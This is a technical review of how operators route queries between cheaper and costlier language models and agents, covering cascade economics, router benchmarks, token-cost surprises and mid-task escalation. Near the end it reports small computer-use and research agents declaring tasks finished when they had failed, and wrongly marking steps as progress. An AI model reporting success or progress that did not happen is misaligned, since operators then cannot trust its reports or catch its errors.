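| Test | Routing | Threshold cascade | Improved cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, accurate estimates | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
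| RouterBench, poor estimates | 71.3 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench, ten models | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics and code, Qwen models | 58.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Open-ended reasoning, Llama models | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

RouterBench is a collection of questions with stored answers from 11 models, five of which were used for the table. The researchers produced its quality and cost estimates by adding random noise to the true values. On SWE-bench, they assumed that the system could check each repair with the same tests that decide whether it counts as correct. This made the later estimate perfect, and looking ahead raised the cascade's score by almost 15 points. The threshold cascade did badly because, with a pass-or-fail signal, it can only accept everything or insist on a pass, which means running every model on problems that none of them can solve.

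For mathematics and code, the researchers told the estimator which test set each question came from. That made it easy to choose between a model trained for mathematics and one trained for code before either had answered, and cascade routing did no better than plain routing. Operators usually have a noisy estimate based on the model's own word probabilities, and the open-ended reasoning test is closer to that situation. On tests of that kind, cascade routing gained at most 1.2 points. The large gains therefore came from information that many operators will not have.

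Ordinary cascades did better in a later test. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tried nine ways of scoring an answer on five question sets, with a pool of eight models from Llama 3.1 8B to MiniMax-M2.7. At the same budget, the best two-model cascade beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model lowered the average accuracy or left it unchanged in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. This is partly due to overfitting, because a longer cascade has more thresholds to tune. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

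Bouchard also explains why a score that predicts the cheap model's errors can still be a poor guide to escalation. Let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of questions that the cheap and the large model answer correctly. Let A₁ be the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer from the cheap model above a random wrong one, and let A₂ be the same probability when "correct" and "wrong" refer to the large model's answers to those questions. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

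π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time, the large one 80%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to whether the large model is right, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 points. If the score mainly reflects how hard the question is for any model, A₂ may also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points. The system then spends much of its money on questions that the large model gets wrong too.

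Bouchard ran simulations that held A₁ at 0.9 while shifting the score from the model's own errors towards difficulty shared by all the models. This shift reduced the gain over random escalation from 3.9 points to −1.1 on a set of mathematics problems. Real scores in two-model cascades had A₁ values between 0.63 and 0.80, which leaves room for improvement.

### What an error costs

None of these comparisons says which policy a particular company should use, because they leave the price of error open. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything in dollars. Each query earns a reward of

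r = −(C + λ_L L + λ_E 1_E + λ_A 1_A)

where C is the running cost and L is the delay. The symbol 1_E equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and 1_A does the same for a refusal to answer. The three λs are the prices of delay, error and refusal, so λ_E is the V of the earlier rule. The best system is the one with the highest average reward, which means the lowest average total cost.

One estimate of the price of error for a medical diagnosis uses American malpractice data. It assumes an average payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a real error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one out of 100 diagnoses. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, which gives a price of $333 per error. This is better treated as a lower limit, since it leaves out all harm to patients who never sue. An operator that can't settle on one price can work out the best policy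 for a range of prices. In the shop example, the same policy is best over an eightfold range.

Zellinger and Thomson then tested cascades on the hardest level of a set of school competition problems. The large model was Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, which writes out long hidden working before it answers. The small model was Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1, none of which does this. The small model answered, then judged whether its own answer was true, and the cascade escalated to the large model if the probability of "yes" was too low. They used 250 problems to set the threshold and 250 to test it.

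If delay cost nothing, Qwen3 alone was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. Because Qwen3, the large model, was slow, this threshold rose to $10 when a minute of delay cost 50 cents, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10. The paper concludes that companies automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available, because a query costs pennies and a mistake usually costs far more.

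Llama 3.1 405B was the exception. With it as the small model, the cascade beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including errors priced at $10,000, although by itself it did worse than the smaller Llama. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to its ability to recognise its own mistakes, and support the explanation with a formula for a cascade's error rate:

e = (1 − d)e₁ + de₂ + Cov(escalated, large model wrong) − Cov(escalated, small model wrong)

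Here d is the share of cases escalated, and e₁ and e₂ are the two models' overall error rates. A covariance is positive if two things tend to happen together. In the shop example, the first two terms give 79.7 errors per thousand, the rate under random escalation. The router prevents 42.6 of these by choosing cases that the cheap procedure gets wrong, but adds back 10.1 because those cases are also harder for the costly procedure. This leaves 47.2, as in the table.

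The exception at $10,000 per error is less secure than it looks. At that price, running costs hardly matter, so the cascade can win only if it makes no more errors than Qwen3. A single wrong answer among 250 changes the average by $40 per question, so one or two problems could decide the result. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made its judgments of its own work look better than they were. It had the correct solutions when grading, and Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be limited.

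The general finding is also limited because the test used only the hardest problems, which left few routine cases where a cascade could save money. The six models in the wider study, including o3 and DeepSeek R1, are now old, dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

More recent prices suggest a higher break-even, at least on one test. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran newer models on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per problem, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Using Fable for every problem would cost an extra $2.89 per error prevented. This figure is only a rough guide, because it would have been $5.78 if Terra had solved one more problem.

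A cascade with a perfect check, which Moon didn't test, would have sent only Terra's two failures to Fable. Even if each had cost as much as Fable's most expensive problem, $1.99, the average cost would have been 15.6 cents, less than using Fable alone, with no errors. No real check is perfect, but this estimate shows how much a good one could be worth.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests cascades of models that grade other models' answers. On seven test sets, a cascade matched the best single language model in its comparison for less than half the cost, and on one of them for 5.6% of the cost. On another test set, HelpSteer2, the best cascade of higher-tier models beat the best single judge of that tier by 3.7 points, but a judge from the other tier beat the cascade by 1.4 points, even with the cascade's threshold chosen in hindsight. A company that compares a cascade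 only with the large model inside it can miss a single model that beats both.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold for a cascade of two procedures using a few hundred cases whose correct results are known. The operator runs both procedures on every case, calculates the running cost plus V times the number of errors for each possible threshold, and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. Once the system is in use, new cases can also be used to set the threshold, provided that staff also check a random sample of those that were not escalated.

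With more procedures, the thresholds affect one another. Bouchard shows that at the best setting, the last dollar spent on escalation adds the same accuracy at every threshold. If it adds more at one threshold, the operator should escalate more cases there and fewer elsewhere. A search based on this condition came within 0.12 points of the result from trying every combination.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes a method that needs fewer examples. The method first corrects each model's confidence, which is often far too high. On a general knowledge test where its accuracy was 75%, GPT-4o mini reported complete certainty on 46% of the questions. Confidences of 0.98 and 0.99 look almost the same, although the second implies half as many errors. The method therefore replaces a high confidence p with log(1/(1 − p)), which gives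 3.9 and 4.6 for these two values. It then fits a logistic regression to about 300 examples to convert the result into a probability of being correct. The log transformation reduced the average gap between stated and actual accuracy by 28%.

The next step is to model how the confidences of neighbouring models vary together, because the large model receives unusually hard cases. In the shop example, the costly procedure errs on 2.8% of all cases but on 7% of those the router sends to it, so an operator who relied on the overall rate would overestimate the benefit of escalation. With a formula for how the confidences vary together, a computer can calculate the expected cost and error rate for any set of thresholds and adjust the thresholds smoothly towards the best set.

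For cascades of three or more models, this improved the trade-off between errors and cost by an average of 4.3% compared with a standard search method, and by 10.2% with 30 or fewer examples. However, according to Bouchard, cascades of that length seldom improve on two models. For most operators, correcting the confidence is probably the more useful half of the method, since any rule that compares a probability with a price needs it.

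### Why list prices mislead

Applying the rule also requires the cost of each procedure, which depends on both the provider's list price and the number of tokens used. Token use varies greatly between models, so a model with a lower list price can cost more to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on every set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. A revised version of the paper covers 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents, and puts the share of reversals at 32%.

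The main cause of these reversals is hidden reasoning, which providers charge for as output. On one competition problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used about 500 tokens of hidden reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both were right, but Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues removed the cost of hidden reasoning from the totals, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The most extreme reversal in the study, a factor of 28 between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, is partly due to settings, because the researchers had not switched on extended reasoning for Haiku.

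Among newer models, one with a lower price per token can still cost more to run. *RealityBench* (2026) reports the cost of running 1,378 items about physical work through various models that accept images. Output tokens cost $1.20 per million for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $2.50 per million for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The full set cost $8.67 with DeepSeek and $0.73 with Gemini, because DeepSeek used an average of 4,903 hidden reasoning tokens per item and Gemini used none.

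The cost of a single case is even harder to predict. Chen and colleagues sent the same competition problems to three models six times each. On average, the most expensive run of a problem used 2.6 times as much hidden reasoning as the cheapest, and in one case 9.7 times as much. Estimating a query's cost from similar earlier queries reduced the average error by only 23% compared with always guessing the model's mean. In Moon's test, half of Claude Fable 5's answers cost less than about 10 cents, but one cost $1.99. An operator can budget for a thousand cases with some confidence, but a router that relies on a precise cost forecast for each case will often be wrong.

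Costs can also differ between settings that are documented as equivalent. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning effort explicitly set to high, and again with it left at the default, which was also documented as high. The explicit setting cost 15% more per call, and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. An operator should therefore measure costs on its own cases with the exact settings it plans to use, and include failed attempts.

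It also has to repeat the measurement. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship model released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks. It was released in July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and by October *RealityBench* listed it at $0.20 and $1.20. If the price of the costly procedure in the shop example also fell to a fifth, or 6 cents per case, the break-even price of error would fall from 93 to 13 cents for a difficult case and from $28 to $4 for a routine one.

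## Choosing a procedure before work begins

To decide whether a case is worth escalating, a router must estimate how likely each procedure is to fail on it. Before any work begins, it has to base that estimate on the request, sometimes along with the earlier conversation and a list of available agents. It can apply written rules, ask a language model, use a classifier trained on past results, or look up similar past cases. Most of these methods use far less compute than running an agent, so their value depends mainly on how well each procedure's failure can be predicted from the request.

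### Written rules and prompted models

A written rule uses features that ordinary software can detect, such as the length of a message or a phrase like "otherwise refund me", to choose a procedure. It needs no training and, like a fixed table, is predictable and takes little compute, but someone has to write it and choose the cut-offs. Rules fail when the surface features they use have little to do with difficulty.

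*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple rules for choosing which model handles a request to a tool-calling agent. Each rule used either the length of the input, the number of tools available or the number of turns in the conversation, with cut-offs set on training data. None did as well as the best single model, which made the correct tool call 82.3% of the time. The rule based on turns came closest, with 80.4%, but cost almost as much as that model. The rule based on the number of tools scored 75.6% and cost 24% more.

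A prompted model reads the request and a description of each option, then picks an option. It needs no training data either, and an operator can add an agent by adding a description. However, every decision requires a model call, and a description, like an agent's card, may not show how well the agent works. Agarwal and colleagues rejected this method because it took 100 to 500 times as long as a small classifier and was not meaningfully more accurate.

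*AgentGate* combines rules with a small language model of 3 to 7 billion parameters that runs on or near the user's device. The model first chooses one of four actions: use one agent, plan a sequence for several, answer directly, or stop because of a safety, privacy or permission problem. If the request needs agents, a second call to the model selects them and fills in details such as the date of a flight. Fixed rules can override the first choice. For example, sensitive content always stops a request, and words such as "first" and "after that" lead to a plan if at least two agents are available.

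AgentGate's fourth action, "safe escalation", means refusing or deferring a request, not giving it a more expensive procedure. Separately, if the small model's confidence in either call is too low, a larger cloud model makes the routing decision instead.

On 400 test requests to services such as food delivery and flight booking, the best-balanced version of AgentGate chose the right action 94% of the time, compared with 74% for rules alone. It also stopped every request it should have stopped, while the rules stopped none. A simpler system, which classified the action and then ranked agents by their similarity to the request, chose the right agent more often than AgentGate (92% against 88%) but let through a fifth of the requests it should have stopped.

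Another baseline, in which the same model treated the agents as ordinary tools, got 24% of the actions right. This result is weak evidence about tool calling in general, because the reported figures are what one would expect from a model that stopped every request. In a trial with 50 requests, using the cloud model lowered the accuracy of the actions from 100% to 98%. AgentGate took about 3.2 seconds per decision on one graphics processor, so a small router can still be slow. The tests measured only the routing decisions, not whether the chosen agents completed the work.

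### Trained classifiers

A classifier reads the request and estimates the probability that each model or procedure will succeed. To train it, developers run every option on thousands of past requests and record which ones succeed. These runs take most of the computation, since the finished classifier may add only a few milliseconds to each request. Its estimates can be wrong when new requests differ from the training data, and developers have to repeat the runs when they add or replace a model.

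Agarwal and colleagues' router, Switchcraft, follows this approach for tool calls, including those in the middle of a conversation. They ran about 122,000 requests from five public datasets through eight models. A program marked each call as correct if its function and arguments matched a reference answer, allowing for harmless differences such as "IL" for "Illinois". Strict marking makes sense because one extra digit in a share order could make the purchase ten times too large.

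The classifier is DistilBERT, a language model with only 66 million parameters that accepts at most 512 tokens. Switchcraft therefore gives it the latest message, a shortened list of tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. The router considers the models that the classifier rates at least 50% likely to be right and picks the one that cost least on the training requests. If no model reaches 50%, the router picks the one with the highest probability.

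| Option | Correct calls | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect router | 89.4% | $0.96 |
| Switchcraft | 82.9% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 82.3% | $4.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | $6.42 |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.2% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3% | $0.86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% | $0.82 |

Switchcraft cost 84% less than GPT-5.3-chat, the most accurate single model, but its small lead in accuracy is not reliable. Its 82.9% accuracy comes from the best of 20 training runs, and the average run scored 81.9%. If a version from an average run costs the same to use, then for every thousand requests it saves about $3.63 and makes about four more errors than GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat would then be better if an error costs more than about 91 cents, as a wrong share order easily could.

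More expensive models sometimes did worse. GPT-5.4 cost 49% more to run than GPT-5.3-chat and was slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to long explanations that sometimes corrupted the tool call. GPT-5-nano beat GPT-5-mini at less than a quarter of the cost. A router that simply moves difficult requests to a more expensive model would sometimes make the results worse. Switchcraft instead estimates each model's chance of success separately.

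The perfect router in the table always picks the cheapest model that will succeed. It scores about 6.5 points higher than Switchcraft, which is the most that better routing could add with the same models. On 7.4% of a separate set of validation requests, Switchcraft chose a model that failed when another would have succeeded. On a further 9.7%, all eight models failed. Fixing more than half of these errors would therefore require a better model or procedure.

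Even the 7.4% may overstate what is achievable. When only one of the eight models was right, Switchcraft failed to choose it 68% of the time. Some of these successes may have been luck, which a router cannot learn to predict. The mistakes with long tool lists look more avoidable. The error rate rose from 15% with one tool to 40% with 11 to 50 tools, probably because long lists did not fit into the classifier's 512 tokens.

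The test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, so the results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar work. In a test with an earlier set of models, a classifier trained on ordinary chat scored 77.5% on tool calls, while one of the same design trained on tool calls scored 82.7%. The tests also scored each turn separately, so they don't measure how often the agent would complete a whole conversation correctly.

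### Retrieving similar cases

A retrieval router keeps a store of past requests and how each option performed on them. It finds the stored requests most similar to the new one and chooses the option that did best on them. It usually measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model produces so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. The router itself needs no training, and an operator can add a model by running it on the stored requests. Lookup takes milliseconds, but the result can be misleading if similarly worded requests differ in difficulty or if the store contains nothing similar.

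Two requests to build a website may look alike even if one asks for a simple personal page and the other for a complex online service. Tang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *VDAR-Router*, try to separate such requests by comparing written analyses of their difficulty. A language model first describes what the request demands in seven areas, including reasoning, knowledge, coding and work as an agent. The router then finds the 30 past requests with the most similar analyses. It scores each model m by the average, over those requests, of

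αpₘ − βcₘ

where pₘ is the model's performance on a past request, cₘ is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. The model with the highest score receives the new request.

With α at 0.8, VDAR-Router scored 75.0% on a sample from RouterBench, against 77.2% for the largest model, at 57% of that model's cost. On a sample from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a newer collection covering 33 models, it scored 56.2% against 57.2%, at 24% of the largest model's cost. The written analysis seems to matter, because when Tang and colleagues compared the requests themselves instead of the analyses, the combined score for performance and cost fell from 48.6 to 42.4 on RouterBench and from 42.6 to 40.0 on LLMRouterBench.

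Routing took 1.46 seconds per request, almost all of it spent writing the analysis. This delay is negligible if an agent then works for several minutes, but it could nearly double the wait for a direct answer.

BoundaryRouter, the system in *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience*, uses retrieval to choose between a direct answer and a full agent. It is meant for a new service that has no record of which answers were right. The service first runs both options on a small set of questions and stores each question with both answers and the time each took. For a new question, the router retrieves similar stored questions by wording and meaning. A language model then uses a written rubric to compare their answers and times, and chooses between the two options.

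The developers tested this on RouteBench, their own set of 87 questions. Thirty were tool-using tasks from GAIA, and 57 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They also used reworded versions of these questions and 87 new questions from the same two sources. GPT-4o gave the direct answers, while the agent used Claude Sonnet 4 for planning and GPT-4o for calling tools. The original questions also formed the router's memory, so the new ones provide the more meaningful test:

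| Procedure on the new questions | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64% | 4.5 seconds |
| BoundaryRouter | 77% | 91.6 seconds |
| Full agent | 87% | 232.2 seconds |

Choosing between the two options at random, with the same average time as BoundaryRouter, would score about 73%, so the router's advantage is fewer than four questions out of 87. A simple rule that answered MMLU questions directly and sent GAIA questions to the agent would have scored 79%, but taken 138 seconds on average. On the reworded questions, the same rule would have scored 70% in 97 seconds, compared with 71% in 93 seconds for BoundaryRouter. Much of the benefit may therefore come from distinguishing exam questions from research tasks, which is already easy to do from their format.

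The memory also helped some routing models much more than others. RouteBench scores routing from 0 to 1 by how accurately a router picks out the questions for each option. On the new questions, GPT-5 scored 0.26 with only a prompt and 0.61 with the memory and rubric. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.56 either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.58 to 0.54 in this comparison, although another table in the paper gives it 0.61 with the memory.

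### From a difficulty score to a workflow

BoundaryRouter chooses between two options, but a difficulty score can also determine how many model calls a case receives. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ODAR*, calculate such a score from 24 features of a question, including its length, sentence structure, mathematical symbols, likely subject and words such as "prove". The estimator adds these features with learned weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 2,000 questions with the target

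d* = ½ × (human solving time ÷ longest solving time) + ½ × (1 if GPT-5.1 failed, otherwise 0)

For questions without recorded solving times, the length of a reference solution takes their place. The predicted score then determines the procedure:

| Score | Procedure | Model calls | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | GPT-5.1 answers | 1 | 41% |
| 0.3 to below 0.7 | GPT-5.1 answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks | 2 | 35% |
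| 0.7 or above | GPT-5.1 answers once and Claude five times | 6 | 24% |

After six calls, ODAR adjusts for differences between the two models and selects the answer whose model assigned its words high and steady probabilities.

The training target reflects how hard a question is for people and for GPT-5.1, but not how much the extra calls would help. A question that GPT-5.1 failed always has a target of at least 0.5, even if Claude would fail too. The estimator may therefore learn to use six calls on questions that neither model can answer. When Ma, Gao and colleagues examined 100 of ODAR's errors, they attributed 66 to the models' limits in knowledge or reasoning and only 8 to rating a hard question as simple.

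The paper reports that ODAR averages 89.6% accuracy across 23 benchmarks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.1 alone and 83.6% for self-consistency, which takes the most common of five answers. However, the individual results in the same table average 84.0%, 74.9% and 78.7% respectively, which reduces ODAR's lead over self-consistency from 6.0 points to 5.3.

ODAR's cost is also unclear. It makes an average of 2.55 calls per question, and the paper treats this as a cost of 2.55 times that of GPT-5.1. But the same table puts the cost of a Claude answer at three times that of a GPT-5.1 answer. If a check costs as much as an answer, the average is

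0.41 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.24 × 16 = 5.65

which is more than the 5 listed for self-consistency. Elsewhere, the paper says that self-consistency costs 1.78 times as much as ODAR, which is hard to reconcile with these prices.

A version of ODAR with open models gives clearer evidence. It used Llama 4 Scout as the cheap model and DeepSeek V3.2 as the expensive one, and averaged 84.4% on eight benchmarks. A single DeepSeek answer scored 80.1%, and self-consistency with five DeepSeek answers scored 82.0%. ODAR cost about 4.5 times as much as one Llama answer, compared with about 5 times for one DeepSeek answer and 25 times for five.

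A score based on surface features can also be manipulated. Making questions look more complex raised ODAR's cost by 154% with almost no change in accuracy, while making hard questions look simple lowered accuracy by 6.4%.

ODAR always uses one of three fixed procedures, whereas DAAO, described by Su, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows*, assembles a workflow for each question. DAAO estimates difficulty with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers. For each number, the network produces a mean and a spread, then draws a value at random from that distribution. Because the rest of the network has to work with any value it might draw, similar inputs tend to get similar numbers.

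DAAO's variational autoencoder learns by predicting whether a workflow will solve the question, whereas an ordinary one learns by reconstructing its input from the compressed numbers. A small additional network converts the compressed numbers into a difficulty d between 0 and 1, and 1 − d is the predicted chance of success.

DAAO then builds the workflow in stages. With a maximum of five stages, it multiplies the difficulty by five and rounds up, so a difficulty of 0.15 gives one stage and 0.5 gives three. At each stage, the system scores methods such as step-by-step reasoning, debate, review and code testing. It adds the highest-scoring methods until their combined score passes a threshold, then assigns each method to one of four models. Training rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty for cost.

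After each training run, a success lowers the difficulty estimate for that question and similar ones, and a failure raises it. This feedback does not fully separate the question's difficulty from the workflow's effect on the result. If a hard question succeeds because it received five stages, its estimate falls, and the next similar question may receive too few. An easy question can also look hard because the system chose a poor workflow.

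Su and colleagues trained DAAO on a fifth of each benchmark and tested it on the rest. DAAO averaged 83.3% on five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. MasRouter, an earlier system that routes among agents and models, averaged 80.7%, and the best single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 74.1%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DAAO scored 55.4% and cost $0.27, while MasRouter scored 52.4% and cost $0.65. Training cost another $2.34 for DAAO and $3.56 for MasRouter. On GAIA, DAAO scored 26.0%, and the next best system scored 17.6%.

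Removing the difficulty estimator lowered the MATH score to 52.2% and raised the cost per problem by 60%, so the estimates seem useful. The score differences amount to about 15 problems out of roughly 490, though the scores are averages of three runs. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may need the longer workflows less often.

### Comparison with simpler choices

A router should outperform a random choice with the same average cost; otherwise its predictions add nothing. It should also offer a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than always using the strongest option, and keep working when the requests change. Each pair in the table lists the alternative's accuracy, then the router's. The symbol ≈ marks an estimate calculated from the published scores and costs, using a random mix of two options.

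| Router | Random choice at equal cost | A strong option every time | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAR | 81.3% / 89.6% | Six calls: under 0.5 points better on common-sense questions | Disguised questions only |
| DAAO | Not tested | Best single model: 74.1% / 83.3% | Trained on code, tested on mathematics: 54.5% |
| BoundaryRouter | ≈73% / 77% | Full agent: 87% / 77% | New questions, same sources |
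| Switchcraft | ≈79.5% / 82.9% | GPT-5.3-chat: 82.3% / 82.9% | Trained on chat, tested on tool calls: 77.5% |
| VDAR-Router | ≈57% / 75% | Largest model: 77.2% / 75.0% | Not tested |
| AgentGate | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

ODAR is the only one of the six whose developers ran a random router with the same number of calls, but inconsistencies in its averages make the 8.3-point gain less certain. VDAR-Router's large advantage over random choice is partly due to a weak baseline, an estimate that mixes only the smallest and largest of 11 models. A mid-priced model might do much better than that mixture.

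DAAO did surprisingly well on unfamiliar questions. When trained on coding problems, it scored 54.5% on mathematics, only 0.9 points less than when trained on mathematics itself. It may have learned something general about difficulty, or much of its advantage may come from workflows that help with almost any question. Testing randomly chosen workflows could show which explanation is right, but the study didn't do this.

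Independent comparisons are less favourable to routers than their developers' own tests. *LLMRouterBench* compared ten methods on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well. Several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from that comparison:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
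|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router listed (Avengers) | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect router | 91.6 |

The best router gained 3.9 points over the best single model, but choosing one model for each dataset would have gained 5.1. Routers may therefore be learning mostly which model suits a subject, rather than which questions within it are difficult. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers and gave a similar explanation for why they fall short of perfect routing. It also found that simply retrieving similar past questions was competitive with more elaborate methods.

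Some trained routers send nearly every query to the same model. In *The Routing Plateau*, Tang and colleagues found that IRT-Router had exactly the same score and cost on RouterBench as always using the smallest model, and that RouterDC matched the score and cost of the largest model on LLMRouterBench. They set up these competing routers themselves, so better tuning might have helped, but they also cite earlier evidence that trained routers tend to settle on a few models.

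Commercial routers often send queries to expensive models. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that commercial ones tended to be more accurate than open-source ones but cost much more. Routers in general underused cheap models that would have been good enough.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. It finds that commercial routers tend to overlook difficulty, match requests by meaning and choose from a poor set of models. A two-model router built to avoid these faults did no better than random routing between two well-chosen models, within the margin of error. Even a router with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty gained at most one percentage point from using more than two models. If a commercial router does worse than random, its set of models is therefore the more likely cause.

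Despite these results, a router could still be useful for one company's work. Switchcraft was trained on about 98,000 examples of a single kind of task, while a general router has to handle almost anything. Before buying or building a router, an operator could test it on a few hundred of the company's own cases against a random mix of procedures with the same total cost and a table that assigns one procedure to each type of request. If the table does as well as the router, it is the better choice because it is easier to maintain and its mistakes are easier to explain.

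*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* suggests that as cheap models become more capable and take on longer tasks, their failures may become harder to predict from the request alone.

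## Escalating after the cheap agent has started

On a long task, choosing an agent once at the start is often not enough. An agent that operates a computer may need 20 to 35 steps, and it can run into problems that weren't apparent from the request, such as a menu that won't open or a missing file. A router that monitors the task can escalate when such problems appear, but the agent may already have changed something. If the shop's agent has recorded a return, a stronger agent has to continue from that record or undo it.

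### Visible failure and silent drift

Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, studied small models that operate a computer by reading its screen, clicking and typing. The models failed in two main ways. In a stall, the agent repeats an action, meets the same error again or moves between a few screens without making progress. Failed runs of EvoCUA-8B, a small model trained for computer use, took on average 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. In silent drift, every step looks plausible but the agent is no longer working towards the goal, perhaps because it opened the wrong page early on. A sizeable share of the failed runs ended with the model reporting that the task was done.

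*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) describes a typical stall in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent had to put a clean ladle on the dining table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. A stronger model took over after nine actions and finished the task in six more.

Drift leaves no such trace. Suppose the shop's agent finds the same shirt in two orders and picks the wrong one. It checks the return period, records the return and sends a polite confirmation without any error message. Software can detect a stall by looking for repetition, but detecting drift requires comparing the current state with the original request, which takes more judgment.

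### Confidence during a task

The simplest signal is the agent's own confidence, which it can state as a number at each step. Developers can also calculate the probability the model assigned to its own words, or run the task several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested all three signals on deep-research questions, which an agent answers through a long series of web searches and page visits. They used three sets of questions and five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and ran each question eight times on each model.

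Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Stated confidence at the last step scored 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals did not help. Agreement among samples can't give an early warning because it requires several finished runs. It also usually predicted success less well than the last stated confidence from a single run.

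Li and colleagues propose that this happens because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had 8.5. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues in searches it soon abandoned, then rose to 95% once it had found the right man.

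The result also doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the question. The main version asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, but two other versions that asked about the final answer showed the same pattern in a test with one model.

Stated confidence at the halfway point is nearly useless to an operator on these questions. About 62% of all runs failed, compared with 68% of runs whose stated confidence was below 80% at that point. When the same threshold was applied at the end of a run, about 95% of the runs it flagged had failed, but it flagged fewer than half of all failed runs.

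Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the agent to finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. They compared this with a method that makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops during a run. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models and on all three question sets. The same model did all the work in both methods, so the comparison doesn't cover escalation to a stronger model.

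### Self-judged progress

An agent can also answer a narrower question, whether its latest steps have made progress. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollab*, use this answer to move control back and forth between a small and a large model. The large model plans the task and takes the first steps, and the small one then continues. At each step, the small model writes a short assessment and marks progress as true or false. If the answer is false, the large model takes over for at most

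B = min(B_max, B₀ + kl)

steps, where l is the number of consecutive "false" answers. With B₀ and k both set to 2, the first stall allows the large model four steps and a second in a row allows six, up to the maximum B_max. Control returns to the small model when the limit runs out or the work is progressing again.

On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, a research agent from Huawei answered 18.3% of questions correctly with a 7-billion-parameter model and 34.6% with a 38-billion-parameter model. AgentCollab scored 33.9% and was 1.36 times as fast as the large model alone. With WebSailor, another research agent, AgentCollab scored 22.5%, compared with 14.2% for the small model and 25.5% for the large one.

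The agents wrongly reported progress about 3% of the time in the Huawei system and 7% in WebSailor. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that the agents corrected over 95% of these mistakes at the next step. Frequent checks seem to matter, since checking only every fifth step lowered the scores to 31.8% and 19.4%. But an agent that has drifted to the wrong goal may still report progress towards it, so self-judgment is probably better at catching stalls than drift.

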